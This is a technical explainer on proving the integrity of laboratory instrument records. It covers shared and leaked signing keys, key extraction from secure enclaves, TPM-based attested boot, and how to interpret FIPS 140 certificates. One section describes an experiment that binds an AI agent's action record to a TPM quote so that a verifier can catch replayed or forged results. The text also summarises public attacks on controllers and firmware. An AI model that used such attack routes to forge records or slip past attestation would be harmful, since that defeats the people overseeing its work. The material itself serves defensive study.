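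A certificate for this arrangement should therefore name the gateway, not the plate reader. The laboratory claims that a particular reader is on the other end of the cable, and seals on the plugs can support that claim, but cryptography cannot confirm it. The gateway must also sit between the instrument and the PC, so that malware on the PC cannot change replies before the gateway signs them. Using one gateway for ten instruments saves money, but anyone who steals its key can forge records for all ten.

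### Shared, leaked and extracted keys

Siemens' *Weak Key Protection Vulnerability in SIMATIC S7-1200 and S7-1500 CPU Families* (11 October 2022) concerns programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run pumps, valves and production lines. Every controller in a product family had the same built-in private key, so an attacker who recovered it from one had it for the whole family. Siemens rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. In a separate bulletin, Siemens explains that it chose fixed keys in 2013 because there was then no practical way to distribute and manage individual keys for industrial control systems. It knew of no related incidents when it wrote the bulletin.

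Siemens has released fixes, but customers must update the controller's project configuration as well as its firmware. According to the advisory, no fix was planned for one affected product, an older PC-based controller. If a laboratory's pump system used an unfixed controller, an attacker could alter commands and readings in transit and obtain the passwords and keys in the controller's configuration. The shared key protected communication and was not used to sign experiments. If a vendor signed execution records with a key shared across a model, someone could buy one used instrument, recover the key and forge records for every other instrument of that model. A laboratory that owns two instruments of the same model can check for a shared key by seeing whether the public keys in their certificates match. Different public keys don't rule out copies of the private keys at the factory.

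PCs use a Platform Key to control which software Secure Boot, a signature check at start-up, will allow to run. The firmware supplier AMI gave PC makers test keys, and some makers forgot to replace them in finished products, a problem known as PKfail. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) reports 813 affected products, and some of the keys were labelled "DO NOT SHIP" or "DO NOT TRUST". Binarly, the security company that found the problem, announced in July 2024 that the private half of one key had leaked (*PKFail*, 2024). According to TechSpot, it had been on the code-sharing site GitHub since 2022.

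CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) notes that no automatic check stopped these keys from reaching finished products. Its last revision, in January 2025, listed three of 15 vendors as affected, three as not affected and nine, including Dell, HP and Lenovo, as unknown. Supermicro had fixed the problem, while Intel said that its affected products were no longer supported. An attacker who exploits PKfail on an instrument PC can run hostile software from the moment the PC starts. The attacker can then copy a signing key stored in a file and sign false records anywhere, but has to use that PC to sign them if the key is in a TPM.

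Robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree had the same weakness as the Siemens controllers. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that Unitree's humanoid robots shared fixed encryption keys, and that some of these keys also worked on its four-legged robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the researchers who discovered the weakness contacted the company in May 2025 and went public on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

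The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a weakness in the keys protecting firmware updates, which appeared to affect every current Unitree product as of 26 February 2026. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) covers two further flaws that give an attacker full control of the G1 EDU. Unitree closed one route of attack in July, but The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version fixes either flaw.

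If a laboratory used such a robot to carry plates, an attacker could take it over and sign false delivery records with any key the robot could use. The shared keys would be unsuitable for signing even if they had stayed secret, because they are symmetric. The same key both protects a message and checks it, so anyone able to verify a record could also forge one.

European law may eventually push vendors to do better. Most duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, apply from 11 December 2027, according to *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026). Mayoral-Vilches, whose company sells robot security, argues that approval granted at sale will become outdated as AI tools make it cheaper to find flaws.

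Separate keys in secure hardware would have prevented the Siemens and Unitree failures, but an attacker who has the machine may still be able to extract them. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD server processors. These processors can run programs in a protected area and sign reports about them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack needs equipment costing less than $1,000, and that the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that the researchers also forged a nonsensical report that passed at Intel's highest trust level.

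AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation because it considers physical attacks out of scope, and the forum post attributes the same position to Intel. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that the purpose of this protection is to withstand physical access. This objection is especially strong for a laboratory whose own operator is under suspicion.

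Most instruments don't contain server processors, but a cloud laboratory might run its orchestrator or verifier on one and offer customers signed reports of which software it used. A dishonest operator who extracted the signing key could change the verifier to ignore a 40 µL transfer and still sign reports saying that the approved version was running. A paper on an earlier attack of this type recommended admitting only machines with specific permission. A list of permitted servers would block reports signed with keys from other machines. It wouldn't help against the laboratory's own server, which would be on the list, so a customer who distrusts the operator should have the verifier run on hardware that the operator cannot reach.

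## Proving what software the instrument started

A key sealed inside LH-0417 identifies the instrument that signed a record, but malicious software on the controller can use the key to sign false records. A verifier therefore needs evidence of what software the instrument was running. This evidence is easiest to collect at start-up, when a computer loads its programs one after another and can examine each one before running it.

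### Refusing software and reporting it

With secure boot, the computer checks a signature on each program and refuses to start one whose signature is missing or wrong. With attested boot, it hashes each program, stores the hash where later software cannot erase it, and starts the program whatever the hash is. Another party then reads the hashes and decides whether to trust the machine.

PCs have a standard version called UEFI Secure Boot. As Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) explains, the firmware keeps one list of certificates and programs it accepts and another of those it rejects. Anyone who holds a Key Enrollment Key can update both lists, and the holder of the Platform Key decides who gets one. The firmware checks the boot loader, which then checks and starts Windows.

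Secure Boot protects the instrument PC while it starts, but gives a remote customer no evidence that it did. If an operator turns it off, a customer who asks about it has to rely on an answer from software the operator controls. Attested boot can provide that evidence, including a record of whether Secure Boot was on, but it does not stop any software from starting.

Attested boot is also more precise than Secure Boot. Secure Boot accepts every boot loader that Microsoft has signed and not revoked, including old versions. Attested boot produces a different hash for each version, so a verifier can accept this year's boot loader and reject one from 2019. A laboratory would reasonably use both.

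### How one register summarises a start-up

A TPM stores these hashes in platform configuration registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that record start-up. It can only ask the TPM to update a register by this rule:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the measurement is the hash of the program about to run, and || means joining two values end to end. Suppose the register starts at zero, and the instrument PC loads its firmware, a boot loader and the core of Windows, whose hashes are F, B and W. The register then takes three values:

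1. R₁ = H(0 || F)
2. R₂ = H(R₁ || B)
3. R₃ = H(R₂ || W)

SHA-256 takes too long to work out by hand, but a toy rule behaves similarly. It multiplies the old value by 10, adds the measurement, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. In this example, F = 12, B = 30 and W = 55.

| Start-up | Measurements in order | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 12, 30, 55 | 12 | 53 | 3 |
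| Modified boot loader | 12, 31, 55 | 12 | 54 | 13 |
| Second and third programs swapped | 12, 55, 30 | 12 | 78 | 34 |

Changing one program changes the final value, even if the other two are genuine. Changing the order also changes it, which matters because a program that loads first can interfere with those that load later. For example, malware that starts before the antivirus software can hide from it.

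The toy rule is easy to cheat. After loading the modified boot loader, an attacker could load a third program whose measurement is 45, and the register would still end at the expected value of 3 (10 × 54 + 45 = 585, which leaves a remainder of 3). With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a program.

Each program has to measure the next one before starting it. By the time a malicious boot loader runs, the firmware has already added its hash to the register, and the boot loader cannot remove it without restarting the PC. But no earlier program measures the first one, so if an attacker can replace it, the replacement can report the hashes of the genuine software and load something else. Designers therefore put the first program in memory that nobody can rewrite, or have the hardware check it. They call this unchangeable starting point a root of trust.

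### The quote, the nonce and the reference values

To use the register as evidence, the verifier has to get its value out of the PC without trusting the PC's software. The TPM does this with a quote, a signed statement of its register values:

1. The verifier sends a nonce.
2. The TPM signs the register values and the nonce with its attestation key, which the laboratory has already tied to this PC.
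3. The PC returns the quote with an event log, an ordinary file that lists each measurement in order.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then recomputes the registers from the log.
5. It compares each measurement in the log with the reference values, the hashes that correct software should produce.

The log needs no protection of its own, because if malware deletes the entry for a bad boot loader, the recomputed register will not match the signed one. The log also reduces the number of reference values the verifier needs. If a laboratory accepts three versions of each of the three programs, the verifier needs only nine hashes with the log, but without it would need all 27 acceptable final register values (3 × 3 × 3).

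Each type of verification failure points to a different cause. A bad signature means someone altered the quote or it came from another machine. A wrong nonce suggests a replay. If the log does not reproduce the register's value, someone has probably edited the log. An unfamiliar hash in a consistent log could come from malware or a recent Windows update, and the verifier needs more information to tell which.

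A nonce shows when a quote was signed, not when the software was measured, so a quote signed at noon may describe a start-up at 08:00. A laboratory can request one quote before the dye run and another after it. TPM 2.0 quotes include a restart counter, so the two quotes also show whether anyone restarted the PC in between, perhaps to run other software and then return to the approved version.

Some instrument networks don't let a verifier send a nonce. Sokolov lists the two alternatives in RFC 9334: timestamps from synchronised clocks, and epoch identifiers, which a server issues periodically for devices to include in their evidence. If the server issues a new identifier every hour, a quote up to an hour old could still pass.

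### An experiment with an emulated TPM

In an experiment on one workstation, Sokolov linked a boot report to a record of what an AI agent did. A simulated start-up filled four registers of an emulated TPM, the last with a stand-in for the hash of the AI model. Sokolov then hashed the outcome in the agent's action record, combined this hash with the verifier's nonce, and had the TPM include the combined value in its quote. The verifier rejected a replayed report and a forged result.

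The checking program examined four cases:

| What changed | What the check found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid signature, fresh nonce and matching registers | Attested |
| A different hash in the model's register | Valid signature, but the registers did not match | Contested |
| The first quote, replayed against a new nonce | The nonce did not match | Expired |
| A forged outcome, presented with the first quote | The outcome did not match the quote | Rejected before any verdict |

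All four results follow from the way quotes work, so the experiment mainly shows that existing open-source tools can carry out the procedure. Sokolov gives five caveats:

- An emulated TPM is ordinary software and provides no hardware protection.
- The checking program did not examine manufacturers' endorsements or use the standard formats for reference values and results.
- The action record was synthetic, with no working agent behind it.
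- The match between the verdicts and the result categories in two draft internet standards is provisional.
- Each verdict had only one test. "Expired" should also cover lapsed keys and endorsements, for example, and the "Contested" case changed a made-up hash instead of a real model file.

The third and fifth caveats matter most for a laboratory. A real agent may take hundreds of actions, and someone has to decide which ones need a quote. Measuring a real model means hashing a file of many gigabytes and making sure the computer then loads exactly that file.

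Sokolov also points out that many models generate their output partly at random. An auditor who reruns the model on the same input may get a different plan. The quote ties one outcome to one reported state of the computer, but it doesn't show that the model would produce that outcome again.

Sokolov separates two questions, which may be the more useful idea for laboratories. The verifier checks the action record against the policy to determine whether someone authorised the action, and returns authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. It then uses the quote to determine whether the computer was in the state that its operator claims, and returns attested, contested or expired. The experiment tested only three of the nine possible combinations, because its record was always authorised.

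In the dye run, a validly approved 50 µL transfer on a PC with a modified boot loader would be authorised but contested. Sokolov considers this the most important failure because the log alone would look normal. If the orchestrator repeated the transfer without approval on a PC with unmodified software, the transfer would be unauthorised but attested. A single pass-or-fail result would hide this difference, which matters because the laboratory would examine the PC in the first case and investigate who sent the command in the second.

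### What a matching report leaves open

The registers record start-up and usually little after it. If an attacker breaks into the control software at 10:00 through a remote-support tool and changes it in memory, the registers still contain the values from the 08:00 start-up, and a quote at noon will match the reference values. Restarting the PC just before an important run shortens the time in which this can happen. It may also remove malware that exists only in memory, along with the evidence of an earlier attack.

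Some systems continue measuring software after start-up. Sokolov mentions Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which can hash files as the computer opens them, and Keylime, which repeatedly checks quotes from a group of machines. Both can miss code that an attacker injects into a program already in memory, and the Linux tool cannot run on a Windows instrument PC.

Many of the files that determine an experiment are not programs, so an ordinary boot report omits them. It would not show the wrong calibration constant from the dye run, a changed method file, which stores settings such as drawing speed and mixing height, or a script that an agent wrote that morning. Standard Windows start-up measurements may not cover the vendor's control software either.

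A laboratory could extend Sokolov's method for the AI model to the calibration and method files by hashing them and adding the hashes to a spare register. The software should hash each file as it loads it, because someone could change the file between an earlier check and its use. Calibration files also change legitimately. If an engineer recalibrates the pump every six months, someone has to approve and sign a new reference value each time, or the next correct run will fail the check.

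### Illumina's iSeq 100 DNA sequencer

Approved software can also have flaws, and a matching hash then shows only that the instrument is running the flawed version. A critical vulnerability in several Illumina instruments, CVE-2023-1968, let attackers run code over a network and led to a recall by the US Food and Drug Administration. An unpatched instrument would have started the software that Illumina released, so its boot report would have matched. A verifier can remove the vulnerable version from its reference values so that unpatched instruments fail the check until someone updates them.

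In January 2025, the firmware security company Eclypsium reported in *Genetic Engineering Meets Reverse Engineering* that Illumina's iSeq 100 sequencer started in a compatibility mode for older systems, with firmware from 2018 and without Secure Boot. The sequencer ran a 2016 edition of Windows 10, and the usual hardware protection against rewriting its firmware was off.

An attacker would first need access to the sequencer, through stolen credentials or an unpatched flaw such as CVE-2023-1968, and then administrator rights. The attacker could then disable the machine or replace its firmware with a version that survives reinstalling Windows. Eclypsium notes that falsifying results convincingly requires knowledge of genetics, but disabling the machine does not. It found no sign that anyone had attacked the firmware.

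The Record's *DNA sequencer company notifying customers of vulnerabilities in popular device* reports that Eclypsium found nine vulnerabilities, four with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Illumina replied that its initial evaluation indicated the issues were "not high-risk" and that it would tell customers if they needed to act. The Record also reports that Illumina had provided a fix. Eclypsium says this fix was for CVE-2023-1968, so it is unclear whether customers received one for the firmware.

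Illumina's assessment is reasonable for a hospital that worries mainly about outsiders, since an attacker must already control the sequencer. It is less reassuring when the laboratory's own administrator is a suspect, because that person may already have the necessary access. Attested boot would not solve the problem unless the firmware were write-protected first. On an ordinary PC, the program that makes the first measurement is part of the firmware, which an attacker could rewrite on the iSeq 100.

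The weaknesses came with a motherboard from another company, IEI Integration Corp, which also supplies makers of medical devices. Eclypsium, which sells tools for finding such problems, examined only the iSeq 100 but thinks it highly likely that other products have the same weaknesses. An instrument maker may have little control over the start-up code on a motherboard it buys.

### When the controller has no root of trust

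The instrument PC is often the easiest part to measure because it may already have a TPM. But the PC's report does not cover the controller, which drives the pump. The PC can query the controller for its firmware version, but modified firmware can return any version number. The controller needs its own report, which requires a root of trust in the controller's hardware.

Siemens' S7-1500 industrial controllers, some of which had the shared communication key, also lacked this root of trust. Siemens' *SSA-482757* (2023) states that the affected models cannot check the integrity of their code as they load it. Someone with physical access could therefore replace the start-up software and run any code.

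The Siemens S7-1500 controllers had a dedicated security chip, but they used it to decrypt firmware. Red Balloon Security's *Critical Architectural Vulnerabilities in Siemens SIMATIC S7-1500 Series* reports that at each start, the chip combines the firmware's header with a master key to produce a seed. The controller derives decryption keys from the seed, decrypts the firmware and runs it. The code that checks the firmware's integrity is inside the firmware.

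The controller stored the secret for communicating with the chip where an attacker could read it. With that secret, an attacker could get the seed for modified firmware from the chip, encrypt the firmware correctly and remove its integrity check. The controller would then decrypt and start the firmware as usual. Because the keys were not specific to each device, an attacker with access to one controller could prepare firmware for more than 100 models. A signature check would have prevented this if only Siemens had held the signing key and the hardware had protected the code that performed the check.

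Siemens rated the flaw's severity at only 4.6 out of 10 because exploiting it requires physical tampering. But Ang Cui, Red Balloon's chief executive, said in Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities in Siemens PLC devices* that skilled attackers could combine the flaw with a remote one and install the firmware over a network.

No software update can add the missing hardware. Siemens planned no fix for the affected controllers and advised customers to restrict access, for instance with locked cabinets. By January 2025, it had released 38 new hardware versions with a different secure boot mechanism. Buyers can distinguish new versions from old ones by order number. For example, the CPU 1511-1 PN has the new mechanism in version 6ES7511-1AL03-0AB0 but not in 6ES7511-1AK02-0AB0.

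A locked cabinet helps protect against visitors but not against an operator who has the key. If a laboratory's reactor uses one of the older controllers, an outside customer should treat any information the controller reports about its own firmware as unverified.

### Reference values and expiring certificates

A verifier can judge a hash only if it knows the expected value, which an instrument vendor may not publish. If so, the laboratory can record the hashes from a newly delivered instrument and use them as reference values. This detects later changes but not problems introduced at the factory, because the reference values already include them. Comparing two instruments of the same model may reveal tampering with one of them.

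Every update makes some of these values obsolete. If a Windows update changes the boot loader, each updated PC will report an unfamiliar hash. Staff who see this happen after every update may start approving new hashes without checking where they came from, and an attacker could then time a change to coincide with an update.

One large update of this kind replaces Microsoft's three 2011 Secure Boot certificates with ones from 2023. According to Microsoft, the certificate for changing Secure Boot's lists expires on 24 June 2026, the one for other companies' boot loaders on 27 June, and the one for the Windows boot loader on 19 October.

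Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that a PC without the new certificates will still start and install ordinary Windows updates, so expiry does not stop an instrument. However, the PC will no longer receive fixes for the start-up software or new entries in the list of rejected programs. If someone later discovers a flaw in a signed boot loader, the PC will go on accepting that boot loader. Attested boot can partly compensate, because the verifier can reject the boot loader's hash without any change to the PC.

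Instrument PCs are more likely than office PCs to miss the replacement certificates. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) says only supported versions of Windows will receive them, and PCs with Secure Boot turned off will not. An iSeq 100 in the condition Eclypsium described would therefore miss them. Microsoft tries to update PCs that it manages and that send it diagnostic data, but an instrument on an isolated network sends none, so the laboratory's IT staff have to update it themselves.

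Some equipment also needs new firmware. NI's *Microsoft 2011 Secure Boot Certificate Expiration* tells owners of four controllers for its PXIe measurement systems to install new versions. The PXIe-8822, 8842 and 8862 need firmware 2026 Q3 or later. Microsoft confirms that laboratories that missed the June dates can still update if the PC can start Windows and install updates.

If a PC has switched to a boot loader signed under the 2023 certificate, resetting its firmware to factory settings can stop Windows from starting. Secure Boot will block the boot loader if those settings contain only the 2011 certificates, and a technician will then have to restore the missing certificate from a USB drive. Updating to a firmware version whose defaults include the 2023 certificate avoids the problem.

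Installing new Secure Boot certificates and a new boot loader changes the attested boot measurements even when everything goes well, because PCs normally measure Secure Boot's certificate lists as well as the boot loader. A careful laboratory would update one PC of each model first, confirm that only the expected log entries changed, and sign the new reference values before updating the rest. It should also keep the old values with their dates, because an auditor may need to check a boot report from before the update.

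## Reading a FIPS 140 certificate

A verifier that accepts a signature from the liquid handler LH-0417 relies on whatever holds the instrument's key. Few laboratories can open a secure chip and test it, so instrument vendors may instead point to a certificate under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that holds keys and computes signatures. The certificate is good evidence about the module, but a buyer can easily mistake it for evidence about the whole instrument.

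The current version, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012 (Federal Register, 2019). ISO/IEC (2012) defines a module as the components inside an explicitly drawn perimeter, the cryptographic boundary. An accredited laboratory tests what is inside the boundary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian partner then review the test report and issue the certificate. The standard includes a warning that compliance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

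US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they require cryptography. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, they must treat data protected by anything else as unencrypted. A university or company laboratory can usually choose whether to use a validated module, unless a contract or funder requires it.

### What the four levels add

The standard sets four levels of requirements across 11 areas, including authentication, physical security and self-tests. The cryptography is the same at every level, so a signature from a Level 1 module is mathematically as strong as one from a Level 4 module. The levels differ mainly in how hard it is to reach or misuse the key. The physical requirements below come from atsec's *FIPS 140-3 overview* (2019), a summary by a company that tests modules.

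| Level | Physical protection | What a dishonest operator would face |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | No special barrier |
| 2 | An opaque cover that shows tampering | Marks on the cover, if someone inspects it |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, protection from direct probing, and a response when someone opens a cover or door | A module that erases its keys when opened |
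| 4 | A tamper-detecting envelope, with protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately induced faults | The same response to drilling, plus defences against tricks with voltage or temperature |

At Level 3, the vendor must also either build in protection against abnormal voltage and temperature or have the module tested under those conditions. Level 4 requires the built-in protection.

The requirements for authentication and key entry also get stricter at higher levels. A Level 2 module must authenticate its operators at least by role, a Level 3 module must identify each operator, and a Level 4 module must require more than one proof of identity. People may type unencrypted keys into a module at Levels 1 and 2, but at Levels 3 and 4 they must encrypt the keys, use a trusted channel or split each key among several people.

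A module can have different security levels in different areas. Apple has submitted a key store whose name includes "SL2/PHY3", meaning Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. A laboratory that wants protection against its own operators should look at the physical level first. I would be wary of physical Level 2 here, because it relies on tamper evidence, which helps only if someone other than the operator examines the chip.

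### Going through one certificate

Certificate 5581 in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* covers the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library for programs written in Go. A company that builds signing gateways for old instruments might well use this library.

| Line | Certificate 5581 | What it means for a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and status | FIPS 140-3, active | Suitable for new systems |
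| Sunset date | 12 November 2031 | The certificate leaves the active list then |
| Overall level | 1 | The lowest level |
| Exceptions | Physical and non-invasive security: N/A | No protection against someone who opens the gateway or measures its emissions |
| Module type | Software | The key's safety depends on the computer underneath |
| Caveat | Valid in approved mode, with no assurance for keys loaded from outside | The vendor has to explain where the signing key comes from |

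The caveat matters when the factory copies keys into an instrument. Even if the module works perfectly, the certificate gives no assurance that the factory generated strong keys.

The buyer also has to check that the product's version matches the certificate. NIST's *Validated Modules* explains that each entry gives the exact version, part number or release, and that a vendor whose details don't match the entry "is not offering a validated solution". A certificate for hardware version 2.1 and firmware 3.4 therefore does not cover a chip with hardware 2.1 and firmware 3.5. The vendor supplies the module's description, and NIST does not check it.

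For software, the tested environment also matters. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) points out that a module on an untested operating system is outside the tested configuration, even where the programme's rules allow moving it there. Hurst also describes a problem that could easily arise on an instrument PC. If a vendor builds a copy of a cryptographic library into its program, updating the operating system's library does not update that copy. One program may contain several copies for different jobs, and only the vendor can tell the laboratory which one signs the records.

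Approved mode means using the module's approved algorithms and services under the conditions in its security policy, a public document that comes with the certificate. FIPS 140-3 modules must indicate when a service uses an approved algorithm, so a buyer can ask to see that indicator on a working instrument. Approved mode may be off more often than buyers expect. *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), a security blog article by 808bits, quotes a sales engineer's estimate that over 90% of customers who buy FIPS-enabled hardware security modules switch FIPS mode off. That is one unnamed person's estimate, but a buyer can easily check whether the mode is on in a given instrument.

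The list of algorithms comes last. It needs to include the signature algorithm the laboratory's instrument uses, since a certificate that covers only encryption would not help. Certificates for individual algorithms cannot replace the module's certificate, because they do not cover how the module stores keys or responds to tampering.

### A certified chip inside a liquid handler

Suppose LH-0417 contains a secure chip with an active certificate, Level 3 physical security and an approved elliptic-curve signature algorithm. The chip generated its own key, and the vendor advertises "FIPS 140-3 Inside". In step 1 of the dye run, the wrong calibration constant again makes the pump move 40 µL instead of 50 µL. The signing then goes as follows:

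1. The controller writes "50 µL from A1 to B1, completed" and sends the text to the chip.
2. The chip hashes the text, signs the hash and returns the signature.
3. The verifier checks the signature, which is valid.

The chip did everything its certificate covers: it kept the key secret, used an approved algorithm and computed the signature correctly. But the certified boundary contains only the chip, and the false number came from the controller outside it. NIST states that validation gives no assurance that a product uses its embedded module correctly, and a vendor may not describe the whole product as validated.

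The chip's authentication does not solve this, because the "operator" that logs in to the chip is the controller's software, so the controller has to hold the password or key. Malware on the controller can use it too, much as attackers could use the secret that Siemens' S7-1500 controllers stored for talking to their security chip.

A newer edition of the international standard, ISO/IEC (2025), defines an attestation record as one that a module generates about the software, firmware or hardware inside it. Such a record could show which firmware the chip runs, but not what the pump did. FIPS 140-3 refers to the 2012 edition, not this one.

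A vendor could draw a larger boundary around the whole controller. NIST allows a module to be a complete product, and one manufacturer is having a cryptographic module for a cockpit voice and flight data recorder tested. With a larger boundary, the tests would cover the integrity of more of the code that writes the records, but they still would not check whether 500 motor steps deliver 50 µL. The certificate would also no longer cover the instrument after any change to the controller's firmware, so vendors have a good reason to keep the boundary small.

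### The end of FIPS 140-2 certificates

Many instruments in use contain modules validated under the previous version, FIPS 140-2. The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to NIST's historical list on 21 September 2026. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) describes this change for buyers and owners of existing systems.

NIST tells federal agencies not to put historical modules in new systems. Agencies can keep using these modules in existing systems, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* confirms that they can also buy them for that purpose. A federal laboratory could therefore buy a replacement board with a FIPS 140-2 chip for a liquid handler it already owns, but should not choose that chip for a new installation. Each agency has to judge the risk based on where and how it uses the module.

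A historical certificate does not mean that the module is broken. The chip in LH-0417 resisted drilling as well on 22 September as it had the day before, although its documents may no longer reflect current guidance. A revoked certificate is more serious, because agencies must stop using the module. If someone reports a specific technical fault, NIST can send the report to the laboratory that tested the module, and the certificate may come off the active list if the fault is confirmed. A buyer should therefore recheck the status periodically after the purchase.

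Voting machines offer a useful precedent for equipment that stays in service for years. Under its *FIPS 140-2 Historical Policy Memo* (2026), the US Election Assistance Commission decides case by case whether a historical module remains acceptable. The manufacturer supplies documents, and a test laboratory confirms the original validation and checks that the voting system uses the module as the module's security policy requires. A laboratory's quality department could review its own instruments in much the same way.

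### The queue for new certificates

FIPS 140-3 replacements have been slow to arrive. By February 2024, only 19 modules had completed validation, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST then introduced interim validations for modules already waiting. These last two years instead of the usual five, so a buyer who sees an interim certificate should check when it expires.

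The backlog seems to be shrinking. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, counted 285 modules under review and 234 in testing laboratories. NIST listed 181 modules under review on 30 November and 226 in laboratories on 28 November. If the counts are comparable, the number under review fell by more than a third in four months, while the number in laboratories hardly changed.

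Individual waits are still long. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, first included post-quantum algorithms in April 2025 and received a certificate for them in November 2026, about 19 months later. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 November update* (2025) gave January 2026 as the planned submission date for the Go module's next version. If certificate 5581 is for that version and the submission was on time, the review took about ten months. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is working to automate parts of the process.

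Several products on the lists could matter to a laboratory. A TPM from STMicroelectronics was back with its testing laboratory in November to resolve reviewers' comments. The main cryptographic library of Windows 11 version 24H2, which an instrument PC might run, had been on the testing-laboratory list since April 2025. No laboratory instrument appears by name on either list.

NIST's *Modules In Process* warns that a listing does not guarantee validation, though a vendor may present a place in the queue as nearly equivalent to a certificate. The laboratory list is even weaker evidence, because NIST runs it as a marketing service for vendors and has no detailed information about the modules on it.

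### Signatures that have to last

A laboratory may keep a liquid handler for more than ten years and its records for longer. A customer could dispute the 2027 dye run in 2038, when quantum computers may be able to break the elliptic-curve key that signed its record. An attacker could then forge backdated records, as after a key theft.

Post-quantum algorithms are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. ML-DSA produces signatures, and ML-KEM sets up keys for encrypted connections. In December 2026, Hurst found that 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered at least one of the two. Seventeen were for software and six were for hardware security modules, which are usually separate devices for servers. Only 14 of the 854 records (1.6%) covered ML-DSA.

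Eight of those 14 certificates were for software, and the other six were for hardware security modules. Hurst's breakdown includes no TPMs or small secure chips that would fit inside an instrument. A buyer who wants a liquid handler to sign with certified post-quantum hardware will probably have to wait, or send the handler's records to a larger module elsewhere in the laboratory. That module could add an ML-DSA signature to each record as it arrives. This second signature would protect the record from later forgery but would not show that the record was true when it arrived.

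The queue makes it harder to predict when this will change. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, announced that the software company SafeLogic had submitted a post-quantum module on 19 May 2026. The module was still under review on 30 November. For an instrument bought now, the vendor's ability to replace the chip may matter more than the chip's current support for ML-DSA.

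### Flaws in certified products

Certified modules have had serious flaws, and 808bits gives several examples. The first, ROCA, became public in 2017. Infineon's code for generating RSA keys chose prime numbers with a recognisable structure, so an attacker could work out some private keys from the public keys alone. The code had been in chips since at least 2012, including chips in products with FIPS 140-2 certificates. Estonia suspended its national identity cards in response. If an instrument had a vulnerable key, anyone with its public certificate could try to forge records, and the laboratory would have to replace the key.

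EUCLEAK, an attack disclosed in 2024, requires physical access to the device. One calculation in Infineon's elliptic-curve code took a varying amount of time, so someone who measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions could recover the private key. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of Common Criteria, another certification scheme. It affected two Yubico security devices, the YubiKey 5 FIPS Series and the YubiHSM 2 FIPS. Owners could not update the YubiKeys' firmware, so they had to replace the keys to remove the flaw. The flaw is a particular problem for laboratories because a dishonest operator already has the physical access needed to exploit it.

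In the third case, the certification requirements contributed to the fault. YubiKey FIPS Series devices with firmware 4.4.2 and 4.4.4 ran the self-tests that FIPS requires at start-up, and left predictable data in the memory they then used for random numbers. Elliptic-curve signatures are very sensitive to this. Each one uses a fresh secret number k, and the signature consists of two values, r and s:

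s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n

Here z comes from the record's hash, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the equation:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − z) mod n

Up to 80 of the 256 bits of k were predictable in the affected devices. An attacker can find d by combining several signatures, though one is not enough. Ordinary YubiKeys did not have the flaw. Yubico recalled the affected devices in 2019 and replaced them.

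### Patching or keeping the certificate

Certification can also delay a repair, as it did in the YubiKey recall. Yubico had corrected the firmware but could not ship replacements until NIST had certified the new version. Go's developers faced a milder delay. In August 2026, the certified module was a snapshot from Go 1.24, while the version from Go 1.26 was still waiting to be certified.

Suppose the vendor of LH-0417's chip finds a flaw in certified firmware 3.4 and releases 3.5. The laboratory can install 3.5 and lose the certificate for a year, or keep 3.4 and its known flaw. FedRAMP leaves this type of decision to cloud providers. They may use a historical module or move early to one still in the queue, but they must record either choice as an open vulnerability.

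When an instrument's records serve as evidence, the choice between installing a repair and keeping the certified version should depend on what the flaw lets an attacker do. If the flaw exposes the signing key, the laboratory should install the repair, because the certificate is worth very little if others can copy the key. It should also generate a new key, since someone may have copied the old one. If the flaw affects only a function that the instrument never uses, it is reasonable to keep the certified version for a few months. In both cases the laboratory should note the date and firmware version, so that an auditor can tell which firmware signed which record.

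### Why to require a certificate anyway, and what else to ask

Despite these failures and its own criticism of the programme, 808bits still considers "no validation, no purchase" a sensible minimum, because the programme drove a good deal of worthless cryptography off the market. A certificate means that an independent laboratory has tested the random numbers, key storage and tamper protection, though it can miss subtle flaws. Without one, a buyer has only the vendor's description of them. "FIPS 140-3 compliant" is a much weaker claim, meaning only that the vendor believes its product meets the standard.

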